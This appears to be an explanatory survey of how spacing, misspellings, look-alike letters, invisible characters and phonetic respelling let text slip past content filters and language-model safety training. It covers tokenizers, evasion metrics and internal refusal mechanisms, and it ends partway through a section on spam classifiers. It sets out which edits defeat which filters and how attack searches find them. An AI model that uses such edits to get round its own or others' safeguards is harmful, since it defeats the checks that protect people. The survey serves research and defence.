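# Spacing, punctuation, look-alike letters and misspellings as a way past AI safety training and content filters

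## Character-level changes, filters and safety training

A character-level change is an edit to the letters, spaces, punctuation or invisible characters of a text that still lets a reader work out the original wording. People make such changes by accident when they type fast, and on purpose to get a text past software that would otherwise stop it. The software may be a filter, which here means any separate system that judges text, from a list of banned words to a trained classifier. It may also be a chatbot's own language model, since developers give these models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

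Character-level attacks targeted filters before they targeted language models. Researchers had already used character edits against detectors of toxic words and fake news when Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues surveyed the field in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021). Language models added a complication because a model that can understand an altered word can also act on it.

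### The families of change

The edits fall roughly into six families, shown here on the word "camera".

| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and punctuation | Spaces, full stops or hyphens go between the letters | c a m e r a, cam.era |
| Letter swaps and typos | Letters trade places, drop out, double, or give way to a neighbour on the keyboard | camrea, camra, cameta |
| Digits for letters | A digit or symbol stands in for a letter of similar shape ("leetspeak") | c4m3r4 |
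| Phonetic respelling | The letters change and the sound stays | kamera |
| Homoglyphs and accents | A look-alike from another alphabet, or an accented letter, replaces the usual one | cаmerа (with two Cyrillic letters), cámerá |
| Invisible characters | Characters that take up no visible space sit between the letters | camera (with hidden characters inside) |

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. Homoglyphs and invisible characters change the look of the text little or not at all, while the other families of edits are visible but easy for a reader to correct mentally. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for applying such edits in tests of language models, calls the invisible kind a pure mismatch between text and tokens, because the model's input changes but a reader notices nothing.

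Most of these edits also appear in harmless text. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) swaps in letters from neighbouring keys to imitate ordinary typing mistakes. A filter that blocked every odd spelling would therefore block a lot of harmless text, a problem called over-refusal.

Synonyms and euphemisms differ from character-level changes because they replace the word itself, so correcting the spelling can't recover the original. Alsmadi and colleagues separate character-level attacks from word-level attacks, which substitute an equivalent word, and from sentence-level attacks, which add, delete or paraphrase sentences. Ciphers and full encodings also differ from character-level changes, because the reader has to decode them. Moving each letter of "camera" one place along the alphabet gives "dbnfsb", and Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain letters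 and digits, gives "Y2FtZXJh".

Studies differ in what they count as a character-level change. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) classifies replacing letters with digits as an encoding, alongside Base64. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve "character injection" techniques, two of which hide the entire text in invisible codes. An average over all twelve therefore includes techniques that are not counted as character-level changes here.

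### From characters to tokens

A computer stores each character as a number. In Unicode, the common standard for these numbers, Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а, which looks like it on screen, is U+0430. A filter that compares these codes against a word list will not find "camera" when it is written with Cyrillic letters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) uses the example of Latin a and Cyrillic а in its tests of a detector of AI-written text.

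Most language models and most trained filters also use a tokenizer, which cuts the text into units called tokens. Each token has an identifying number, which the model uses to look up a list of values, so the shapes of the letters play no part. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a body of text, mostly by frequency, so they keep common words whole and split rare ones. In *TokSuite*, which presents fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that even a misspelling like "teh" may get its own token if it appears often enough in the training text.

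Three methods of building the vocabulary dominate, and Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains them on a toy text that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters and keeps merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Here "u" and "g" stand side by side 20 times, more than any other pair, so "ug" becomes the first new token. WordPiece also builds upwards from characters, but it divides the count of a pair by the counts of its parts:

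score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

The score for "u" and "g" is 20 / (36 × 20), or about 0.028. The score for "g" and "s" is 5 / (20 × 5), or 0.05, so WordPiece merges those two first. Their score is higher because "s" never appears in the toy text without a "g" before it. Unigram instead starts with a large set of candidate pieces, gives each a probability, and repeatedly removes the pieces it can lose with the least harm until the vocabulary is small enough.

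The methods also split new text differently. BPE applies its learned merges in order, WordPiece takes the longest piece it has from the front of the word, and Unigram picks the most probable way to split the whole word. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) give the example of "instructions", which all three tokenizers keep as one token. When an f is added to the front, BPE produces "fin", "struct" and "ions", and WordPiece produces "fins", "truct" and "ions", while Unigram still keeps "instruction" in one piece. A classifier that has learned to react to the intact word no longer receives it as one token under BPE and WordPiece, so Evans and colleagues recommend Unigram-based classifiers.

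That protection is probably narrow, because Unigram can recover a word only if it is still intact in the string, with extra characters attached. If someone swaps two letters in the middle or replaces a Latin a with a Cyrillic а, no way of splitting the string produces the original word. The company ProtectAI built its first detector of prompt injections (instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that processes it) on DeBERTa-v3, a model family with a Unigram tokenizer. The detector still failed to flag most of the altered texts that Hackett and colleagues gave it.

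Fragmentation is the splitting of a word into more or different tokens than its usual spelling produces, and a small edit can cause it. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is a single token, but swapping two of its letters splits it into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and Kong found that replacing random characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting random whole words at the same rate. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the neighbouring ones unchanged, whereas one wrong character makes the tokenizer split the whole word differently.

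Not every tokenizer breaks up words this way. ByT5 works on raw bytes, the small units in which computers store text, so an edit changes a few bytes and leaves the rest alone. Its sequences are longer, though, at about 4.4 tokens per English word. Tokenizers also differ in how they handle invisible characters. Of the fourteen tokenizers Altıntaş and colleagues compared, eleven keep zero-width characters as tokens, ByT5 keeps them as bytes, and only two convert or remove them, which is a simple case of normalization (converting variant characters or spellings to a standard form).

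### The path of a request

A request to a guarded chatbot typically travels like this:

user's text → input filter → language model → output filter → answer

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes production systems this way, sometimes with an additional detector that works on the model's internal activity. A guard classifier is a filter placed before or after a language model to catch harmful requests, answers or injected instructions. It has its own tokenizer, which need not match the model's, and it may be very small. Meta's Prompt Guard, one of the detectors Hackett and colleagues tested, has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while chat models commonly have billions. The output filter checks the answer rather than the request, so disguising the request does not hide an answer written in ordinary spelling. Text on a social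 network takes a shorter path, through a filter to a human reader.

Altered text can cause two kinds of failure, which need different fixes. The input filter may misread the text and let it pass, or the model may read it correctly and still not refuse, because a refusal learned on normally spelled requests may not carry over to fragmented ones. Only the first failure matters for a spam filter, and only the second for a model run without a filter.

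Getting harmful help from a guarded model requires the filter and the safety training to fail on the same text, and the model must still understand that text. A lightly edited request may still be caught by the filter, while a heavily edited one may get through but be too garbled for the model to understand. The range of edits that work depends on how much better the model copes with damaged text than the filter does, and language models cope rather well. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) gave models school mathematics problems with every character as a separate token, and the models kept a substantial part of their ability to solve them.

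*Latent Undertow* (2026) distinguishes edits that preserve intent, where a human reader takes the altered and the clean text to express the same wish, from edits that preserve behaviour, where the model's response stays the same. Heavy edits can leave the intent clear to a human reader but still change the model's response.

In a small demonstration, Evans and colleagues tested whether a filter caught the original and altered versions of a text, and whether the target model understood the altered one. In all three of their cases, the filter caught only the original. The model handled both versions alike, but produced nothing undesirable in response to either. The demonstration shows that a filter can miss altered text that the model handles like the original, but it doesn't show how often this leads to harm.

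### Evasion rate and attack success rate

The evasion rate measures a filter by the share of offending texts it passes after alteration. The rate depends on whether the count includes texts that the filter missed before they were altered. Suppose a filter catches 80 of 100 harmful texts, and after alteration catches only 50, all of them from the original 80. Evasion is 50% if all 100 texts are counted, but 37.5% (30 out of 80) if only the texts the filter first caught are counted. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) takes the stricter view that an attack can only break a decision the judge got right. It also sends each judge the same clean text twice to find out how often the verdict changes without an attack.

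The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer from the model. A person or program must read the answers and decide which ones count as harmful. The term is used loosely, however. Hackett and colleagues apply it to the share of altered texts that a guard classifier classifies as benign, which is an evasion rate.

Even true success rates are hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if both are valid estimates of quantities that it makes sense to compare. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. The same mistake is easy to make in tests of language models, because some studies allow a single attempt per request and others count the best of many. If each attempt succeeds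 independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and 100 attempts, that is about 87%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the success rates of an automated attack search both per attempt and per scenario. For cyber misuse, influence operations and several other areas, individual attempts rarely worked, but the search found at least one working attack in most scenarios.

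Comparing an evasion rate with an attack success rate is a worse mistake, because the first counts inputs that get past a filter and the second counts inputs that make the model do what the attacker wants. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured both for prompt injections, though not specifically for altered spellings. Of the injections that a detector confidently passed, between 39% and 44% hijacked the target model.

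Nor can one simply multiply the two rates to get the risk of the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers of defence tested on the same inputs. Let p₁ be the share of texts that get past the filter and p₂ the share that would draw a harmful answer from the model alone. The share that does both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two events. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.3, the result is 0.24 if the events are unrelated, and about 0.15 if ρ is −0.5. In the injection tests they were close to unrelated, because injections that the detectors caught would have worked about as often as those they missed. For character-level changes a negative ρ is quite plausible: the more an edit garbles a text, the likelier it is to slip past the filter and the less the model can do with it.

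An attacker who knows the defence will also look for texts that beat both layers, so separate tests of each layer may not predict how well they work together. Results also depend on the attack used. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the same guard classifier cut one automated attack's success from 74% to 3%, but let 19% through against another with a thirtieth of the search budget.

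## Why models understand altered spellings but may not refuse them

The most common explanation is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining does. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a huge amount of text, including typos, slang and odd formatting. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, mostly in standard spelling. A model could therefore understand a misspelled request but fail to refuse it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this problem mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken* (2023).

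The explanation holds only if models understand altered text, refuse it less often than normal text, and do so because safety training left such text out. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

### How well models read damaged text

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* grew out of an attempt to stop students from using chatbots in online exams. The researchers put invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark of a question. A student sees the normal question, but a chatbot given a copy receives heavily damaged text, in which "the" becomes six tokens. The researchers then counted how many school mathematics problems various models still solved.

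| Model | Clean text | 1 hidden character after each visible one | 2 hidden | 3 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Splitting words into letters doesn't explain most of these losses. When every character was a separate token but no hidden characters were added, Llama 3.1 70B still solved 88.3% of the problems. Splitting hurt small models more, and the accuracy of the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

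Misleading tokens seem to reduce accuracy more than small ones. With the letter A inserted after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than with two As after each. The tokenizer had merged many of the single As with neighbouring characters. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, a single A no longer reduced accuracy more than two did.

The researchers think models more likely recover the meaning of damaged text gradually, as it passes through their layers, than by a rule such as skipping every second character, which was their first guess. When the models wrote out the cleaned question, they produced ordinary whole-word tokens. They also did much worse on longer texts, where a rule would work just as well. With thinking mode off, a long, irrelevant introduction cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy on damaged text from 43.4% to 5.2%, while its accuracy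 on clean text barely changed. Telling Qwen3-30B to clean up the text before answering raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, so the model could recover more than it did by default.

That study only inserted characters. *Word Form Matters* (2025) scrambled the letters inside words and compared models' internal representations of the scrambled words with those of the originals. The representations became gradually less similar as the scrambling increased. The models relied mainly on the word's letters and made little use of the surrounding sentence.

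*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examines how a model puts a split word back together. Busigin and Pinter gave Llama 2 7B words both as the single token it normally receives and in two pieces. To find which part of the network made the difference between splits that worked and splits that failed, they copied internal activity from the former into the latter, a method called activation patching. Near the very start of the network, the attention part of the layers, which moves information between tokens, sends a signal from the first piece to the last. The MLP part of the layers, which transforms the information at each token, combines the two into something close to the whole word. In the twelve models they studied, this happened within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

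Models read fragmented text well on average but can lose individual words. Llama 2 reads "advanced" correctly when it is split into "ad" and "vanced", but when the pieces are "advance" and "d", it continues as if the d began a new word. The model predicted the same next token as for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits it rebuilt best, and 24% of the time in the fifth it rebuilt worst. *From Tokens to Words* reports that 23% of the multi-token words it examined never became readable from the model's activity at their last token.

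*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that this ability comes from pretraining alone. The study ran three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the text unchanged but split into random tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. Base models, which have had only pretraining, produced near-gibberish when every character was a separate token, but they still recognized the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated oddly split words 90.8% of the time, and the chat version 92.0%. Neither could reliably tell an oddly split word from a misspelled one.

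Zheng and colleagues infer that a base model treats the text as full of misspellings and continues in the same style. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, stops this because it separates the user's turn from the model's. This complicates the mismatch explanation, because the instruction data also came in normal tokens, yet the model still answers abnormal ones fluently. If answering carries over and refusing does not, the lack of altered text in later training can't be the only reason models fail to refuse. Refusal might be more fragile because it rests on fewer examples, or because it depends more on particular words.

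### The same text in different tokens

A misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens, so it can't show which change weakens refusal. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) kept the letters the same and moved only the token boundaries. For example, Llama 3 normally receives "penguin" as "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. They tested three fairly small open models: Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion.

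Geh and colleagues first tested comprehension on 15 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell smoothly as the tokens moved further from the usual ones. They then sampled different ways of splitting one harmful request into tokens and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with low scores for refusals or useless answers and high scores for specific, relevant ones. The usual tokens tended to get the lowest scores, and scores generally rose as the tokens became more unusual. For Llama 3, scores fell again with the most unusual tokens, and Geh and colleagues think this may be because the model was losing the meaning.

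That was a single request, so they also searched for the tokens most likely to draw a compliant answer across three sets of harmful requests. On AdvBench, a widely used set, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.28 for Llama 3, from 0.02 to 0.15 for Gemma 2 and from 0.02 to 0.21 for OLMo 2. These scores measure average answer quality, not the share of requests that succeeded. The method beat three established attacks on Llama 3, but at least one of them did better in most tests on Gemma 2 and on OLMo 2.

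The same tokens also got past guard classifiers more often. Llama Guard, which shares a tokenizer with Llama 3, missed 3% of the AdvBench requests in their usual tokens and 16% in the tokens the search had found for the chat model. Both percentages are of all requests, including those the guard missed in their usual tokens. ShieldGemma, a guard built on Gemma, missed 53% in the usual tokens and 63% in the tokens from the search.

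Geh and colleagues explain this with a version of the mismatch idea. They argue that pretraining is large enough for models to understand the same text under many different splits into tokens, but safety training is too small for refusal to generalize in the same way.

This is the clearest evidence that segmentation by itself can weaken refusal, but it is much less useful for estimating the risk from ordinary typing. Users of a hosted chatbot normally send characters, which the service's own tokenizer splits into tokens. An attacker needs a way to enter tokens directly, and the search requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. The search also looks for the most harmful way to split a request, so its results don't show what an average misspelling would do. Still, if models interpret oddly split words as misspellings, as Zheng and colleagues found, real misspellings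 may well have a similar effect.

### Phonetic respelling in Hindi and English

Many people in India mix Hindi and English in text messages, write both in Latin letters, and spell English words by ear, such as "dezain" for "design". Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests written this way. These spellings probably appear in pretraining data but not in safety training data.

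The researchers rewrote 460 harmful prompts in 23 categories as hypothetical scenarios in plain English. They then mixed in Hindi and respelled the sensitive words by hand, which affected about 11% of an average prompt. Four models answered each version six times, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were harmful. Human annotators agreed well with its judgments in the two samples they checked.

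| Model | Plain English | Hindi-English mix | Mix with respelling | Relevance in plain English | Relevance with respelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates. The relevance columns come from a measure that Aswal and Jaiswal introduced to check whether a model had understood the prompt:

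relevance = relevant answers / (relevant answers + irrelevant answers)

Refusals don't count in this formula, so it only measures understanding in the cases where the model gave an answer.

Respelling raised the success rate a lot on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, and their answers stayed on topic, as the mismatch explanation predicts. For both models, the confidence intervals for the mixed and respelled versions don't overlap, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. Respelling didn't raise the success rate on Gemma or Mistral, and it made their answers less relevant. Mistral had less room for an increase because it already gave harmful answers to two thirds of the plain English prompts. For these two models, respelling seems to have reduced understanding about as much as it reduced refusal.

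Adding a well-known jailbreak template, such as an instruction to play an immoral character, made the respelled prompts much less effective on the two better-defended models. Depending on the template, the success rate fell from 0.50 to between 0 and 0.18 on GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.63 to between 0 and 0.21 on Llama. Their developers had probably trained them to refuse such templates, which fits the idea that refusal depends on patterns covered in training.

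Separate filters also missed many of the respelled prompts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of the English prompts but only about 7% of the respelled ones. Perplexity filtering, which blocks statistically unusual text, could not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones written in the same style. In image-generation tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused far fewer of the mixed and respelled prompts than of the English ones, but a later filter blocked many of the images.

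#### How much is language and how much is spelling?

For GPT-4o-mini, mixing in Hindi added about 14 percentage points, and respelling added another 25. For Llama 3, each step added about 28 points. For Gemma, the entire increase came from mixing in Hindi.

These differences don't fully isolate the effect of spelling, because Aswal and Jaiswal didn't test plain English prompts with respelled words. Respelling might work only when the prompt is already in an unfamiliar mix of languages. In the example they print for their internal analysis, the respelled version also has more Hindi words than the mixed-language one, so part of the difference between those two versions may be due to language.

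Language can have a large effect by itself. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, mixed English into ten other languages without deliberate misspellings. On requests that are harmful in any culture, the average attack success rate rose from about 9% to 68% for phi-4B, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B. These increases are larger than most of those Aswal and Jaiswal got from adding Hindi, but the two studies used different prompts, languages and judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

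It may never be possible to fully separate the effects of misspelling and tokenization in mixed-language text. Its spelling conventions are inconsistent, as Banerjee and colleagues note, so even a writer who isn't trying to misspell anything can produce rare spellings and unusual tokens. A cleaner test would use plain English and compare misspelled words with correctly spelled ones split into the same number of tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) built a dataset of this kind, but used it to study how models process typos rather than refusal.

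### Where refusal gets lost inside the model

Aswal and Jaiswal also used integrated gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to a refusal in Llama 3 8B. In the plain English and mixed versions of their example, the sensitive words contributed strongly to refusal up to the 8th layer, and some of them up to the 16th. In the respelled version, where these words had become fragments or Hindi words, the contribution mostly disappeared.

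The example is only illustrative, because the researchers analysed prompts on which they already knew respelling had worked. Scores can also drop without misspelling. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, an important word's score fell from 0.87 to 0.41 when the text around it changed to Hindi, even though the word itself stayed in English. Low scores on sensitive words therefore occur alongside lost refusals, but they don't show that fragmentation is the cause.

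Their second method used layer probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, one for each layer. They trained the probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts in plain English, then applied them unchanged to respelled prompts. On plain English, the probes were about 99% accurate at every layer. On respelled prompts, accuracy started near 50%, no better than guessing, and reached up to 99% between layers 7 and 17. It then fell sharply and was near 50% again from layer 24 to the last layer, 32.

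By the middle of the network, then, the model's representation of the respelled text is much like that of its English counterpart, which fits what is known about how models rebuild words. The two representations diverge in later layers. Aswal and Jaiswal take layer 17 as the boundary beyond which refusal depends on the surface form of the text. Training only the layers above it to respond to respelled prompts as they do to English ones restored part of the lost refusals.

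The probe results have other possible explanations. A probe trained on English can fail because the information is missing or because the model stores it in a different form. The harmless prompts also came from a general collection of everyday instructions, so a probe might have learned to recognize topics rather than harm. And since late layers prepare the output, some of the difference may just reflect the language the model is about to answer in.

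A model could plausibly register harm without refusing. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models encoded a judgement of harm separately from the decision to refuse, and a single direction in their internal activity controlled refusal. If altered text activates the judgement of harm but not the refusal direction, the model would understand the request and still answer it.

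### From missing training data to harmful answers

In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) tried to link every step from the training data to the final answer. They tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

Researchers searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets for deliberately fragmented prompts and found none. When they tested their method on known cases, it caught at least 99% of them at the levels of alteration that matter for attacks. If the examples were a random sample, this result would put the true share of such prompts below about 0.01% with 95% confidence. But companies rarely publish the data they use for safety training, and may well include altered text in it. The researchers also looked only for deliberate fragmentation, so the public datasets could still contain ordinary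 typos.

Li and colleagues next used an automated search to alter requests that the models had refused, aiming to break up the safety-relevant words. In 80% to 100% of cases, the model's first token no longer began a refusal. When they changed only selected words, changes to the safety-relevant ones caused the disruption, which suggests that general messiness was not the main cause. Using activation patching, they located the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of the layers.

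That fits well with the results of Aswal and Jaiswal, whose probes stopped working in about the last quarter of Llama 3's layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) instead places refusal in the MLP layers and the middle blocks of the network. The findings may be compatible, because that paper looked for the parameters that carry refusal, while Li and colleagues looked for where the model's activity changes when refusal fails. The middle layers could produce a signal that only takes effect later.

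When a refused prompt flipped, meaning the model's first token was no longer a refusal, the model gave a harmful answer only 48% of the time, with a range of 29% to 65% across models. Since 80% to 100% of the refused prompts flipped, roughly 38% to 48% of them ended in harmful output. The harmful output rates are uncertain because they varied by up to 18 percentage points depending on which model judged the answers. The ranking of the conditions stayed the same across judges, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates.

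This work comes closest to a causal account, because the researchers intervened in both the words and the model's internal activity. Its weakest point is the link to training data. Public datasets lack fragmented prompts, and models fail to refuse such prompts, but the best way to test whether the two are connected is to add the missing prompts to the training data and see whether refusal returns. When Li and colleagues did this, they could not reliably restore refusal without making the models refuse harmless requests too. They concluded that the missing data is necessary to the explanation but not sufficient.

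### Rival explanations

*Jailbroken* calls a second cause of failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text naturally and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict, for example by telling the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. Misspelling a word doesn't add an instruction of this kind, so competing objectives are unlikely to explain why spelling alone would matter. They may contribute when an attack combines altered spelling with role-play or, as in Aswal and Jaiswal's prompts, a hypothetical scenario.

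Another possibility is that safety training is shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, connect this to language models' tendency to continue whatever answer they have begun. This mostly complements the mismatch explanation. Altered spelling could explain why an answer doesn't start with a refusal, and shallow training why the model doesn't switch to refusing a sentence later. But more than half of the flips that Li and colleagues produced did not end in harm, so the opening doesn't fully determine the rest of the answer.

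A more serious competing explanation is that refusal depends on formatting, whether or not any harmful word is broken up. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes experiments that fixed the opening of a base model's answer. Two openings used the word "Okay" and differed only in punctuation and spacing. With one, the model refused selectively, somewhat like a safety-trained model, and with the other it tended to comply. In *Mind the Inconspicuous*, Yu, Luo and colleagues found that extra end-of-text control tokens, which carry no words, moved both harmful and harmless prompts closer to the model's internal boundary between refusing and answering. In some open models, even one extra space after the fixed text that surrounds a request can weaken refusal.

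Fragmentation can't explain these results, because the harmful words stay whole. So some spacing and punctuation attacks may work partly through formatting. Formatting is less likely to be the main cause in Li and colleagues' experiments, where it mattered which words they altered.

Character-level changes may also be one case of a broader weakness, in which refusal fails on any phrasing that safety training didn't cover. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, changed requests from asking how to do something to asking how people used to do it, with every word spelled normally. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with up to 20 rewordings per request. The 88% figure overstates the effect of a single rewording, since a success rate of about 10% per independent attempt would be enough to reach it,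 but the increase is still large for a change of tense. *PAST2HARM* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and attributes the weakness to training sets in which nearly all harmful requests are in the present tense.

This broader account keeps the mismatch idea but gives fragmentation a smaller role. Unusual tokens would be one of many ways a request can differ from the training examples, along with an unexpected tense or language. Geh and colleagues' experiment shows that unusual tokens alone can get a request past safety training, but the past-tense results show that they aren't necessary.

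How well extra training works might distinguish the two accounts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could defend GPT-3.5 Turbo against past-tense requests by adding past-tense examples to its training data, as one would expect if missing examples were the whole problem. The same approach has so far not worked for fragmented text. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with unfinished prompts, where safety tuning on some kinds made a model more vulnerable to most of the kinds left out. One possible reason for the difference is that a past-tense request still contains the words that refusal normally depends on, whereas a fragmented word requires the model to learn to refuse many different sets of pieces, most of which also occur in harmless text.

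## Experiments on toxicity, spam and AI-text classifiers

An ordinary text classifier only labels or scores a comment, an email or an essay, so these experiments don't involve refusal. Most of the classifiers that researchers attacked before 2025 are obsolete, but the results still show fairly clearly what makes a classifier fragile.

### Perspective and the first spacing tests

Perspective, a service from Google and its sister unit Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine sample phrases from the service's demonstration website and altered the offensive words by hand. They put a full stop or spaces inside a word, doubled a letter or swapped two letters. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%.

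The test covered only nine phrases on a single day, so it is a demonstration. The attack allowed trial and error until an edit worked, and Perspective handled random misspellings somewhat better. The low scores therefore show what a persistent attacker could achieve, and an ordinary typo would probably have lowered them less. Edits that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could have kept a list of them. Perspective also seems to have relied heavily on single words, which would explain why damaging one word was enough. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the insults with "not", the phrases still scored 65% to 84%.

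Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, automated the edits and ran them on seven hate-speech classifiers. Two of these worked on short runs of characters and five on whole words. The study measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful. An F1 of 0 means the classifier catches no hateful texts.

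| Change to the hateful texts | F1, two character-based classifiers | F1, five word-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Two letters swapped within words | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Digits for letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| One space inserted in each main word | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| 10 to 50 common words added at the end | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |

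The word-based classifiers had a fixed vocabulary and treated everything outside it as the same "unknown" word. Removing the spaces turned a whole comment into one unknown word, so the result depended entirely on whether the classifier had learned to associate unknown words with hate. One classifier had learned to associate them with harmless text. The character-based classifiers still received most of the usual letter sequences. Current tokenizers split an unfamiliar word into fragments instead of discarding it, so the zeros in the right-hand column are unlikely to recur in exactly that form.

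Attacks that add words leave the hateful text unchanged. They hurt character-based classifiers more than any respelling did, because they make the hateful text a smaller share of the input.

#### What happened after a repair

Gröndahl and colleagues also retested the nine altered phrases from 2017 on Perspective. The phrases now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, so Google had evidently updated the service, and most of the old edits no longer worked. But removing all the spaces and adding the word "love" lowered every phrase's score to between 0.15 and 0.37, within the range below 0.40 that Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

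This is the closest the early work came to testing a repaired classifier. Fixing the known edits didn't stop a new one from working, at least on these nine phrases, but the result doesn't show how a later repair would hold up. The 2017 and 2018 scores come from versions of Perspective that Google had replaced by the time Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins tested it in *Critical Perspectives* (2023). They tested it after another model update and found it weak on several kinds of toxic language.

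Gröndahl and colleagues based their claim that the altered text stays readable on earlier psychological research, which suggests that the middle letters of a word matter less to readers than the first and last. They therefore put typos only in the middle letters. Text without spaces takes more effort to read, but they argue that someone who wants to get a message across will accept that.

### Choosing which words to misspell

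Trying edits by hand is slow, and random edits waste most of their effort on words that don't matter. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, presented an attack called DeepWordBug that first estimates how much each word contributes to the verdict. The simplest of its four scoring rules compares the classifier's output with and without the word:

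importance of a word = output for the full text − output with that word replaced by "unknown"

DeepWordBug then misspells the most important words, making at most 30 character edits per text. The researchers tested it on eight datasets, including a collection of spam and ordinary email from Enron.

| Classifier of Enron email | Accuracy, unaltered | Random edits | DeepWordBug, range over four scoring rules |
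|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based network | 96.4% | 67.8% | 25.8%–56.3% |
| Character-based network | 95.6% | 85.5% | 75.4%–85.1% |

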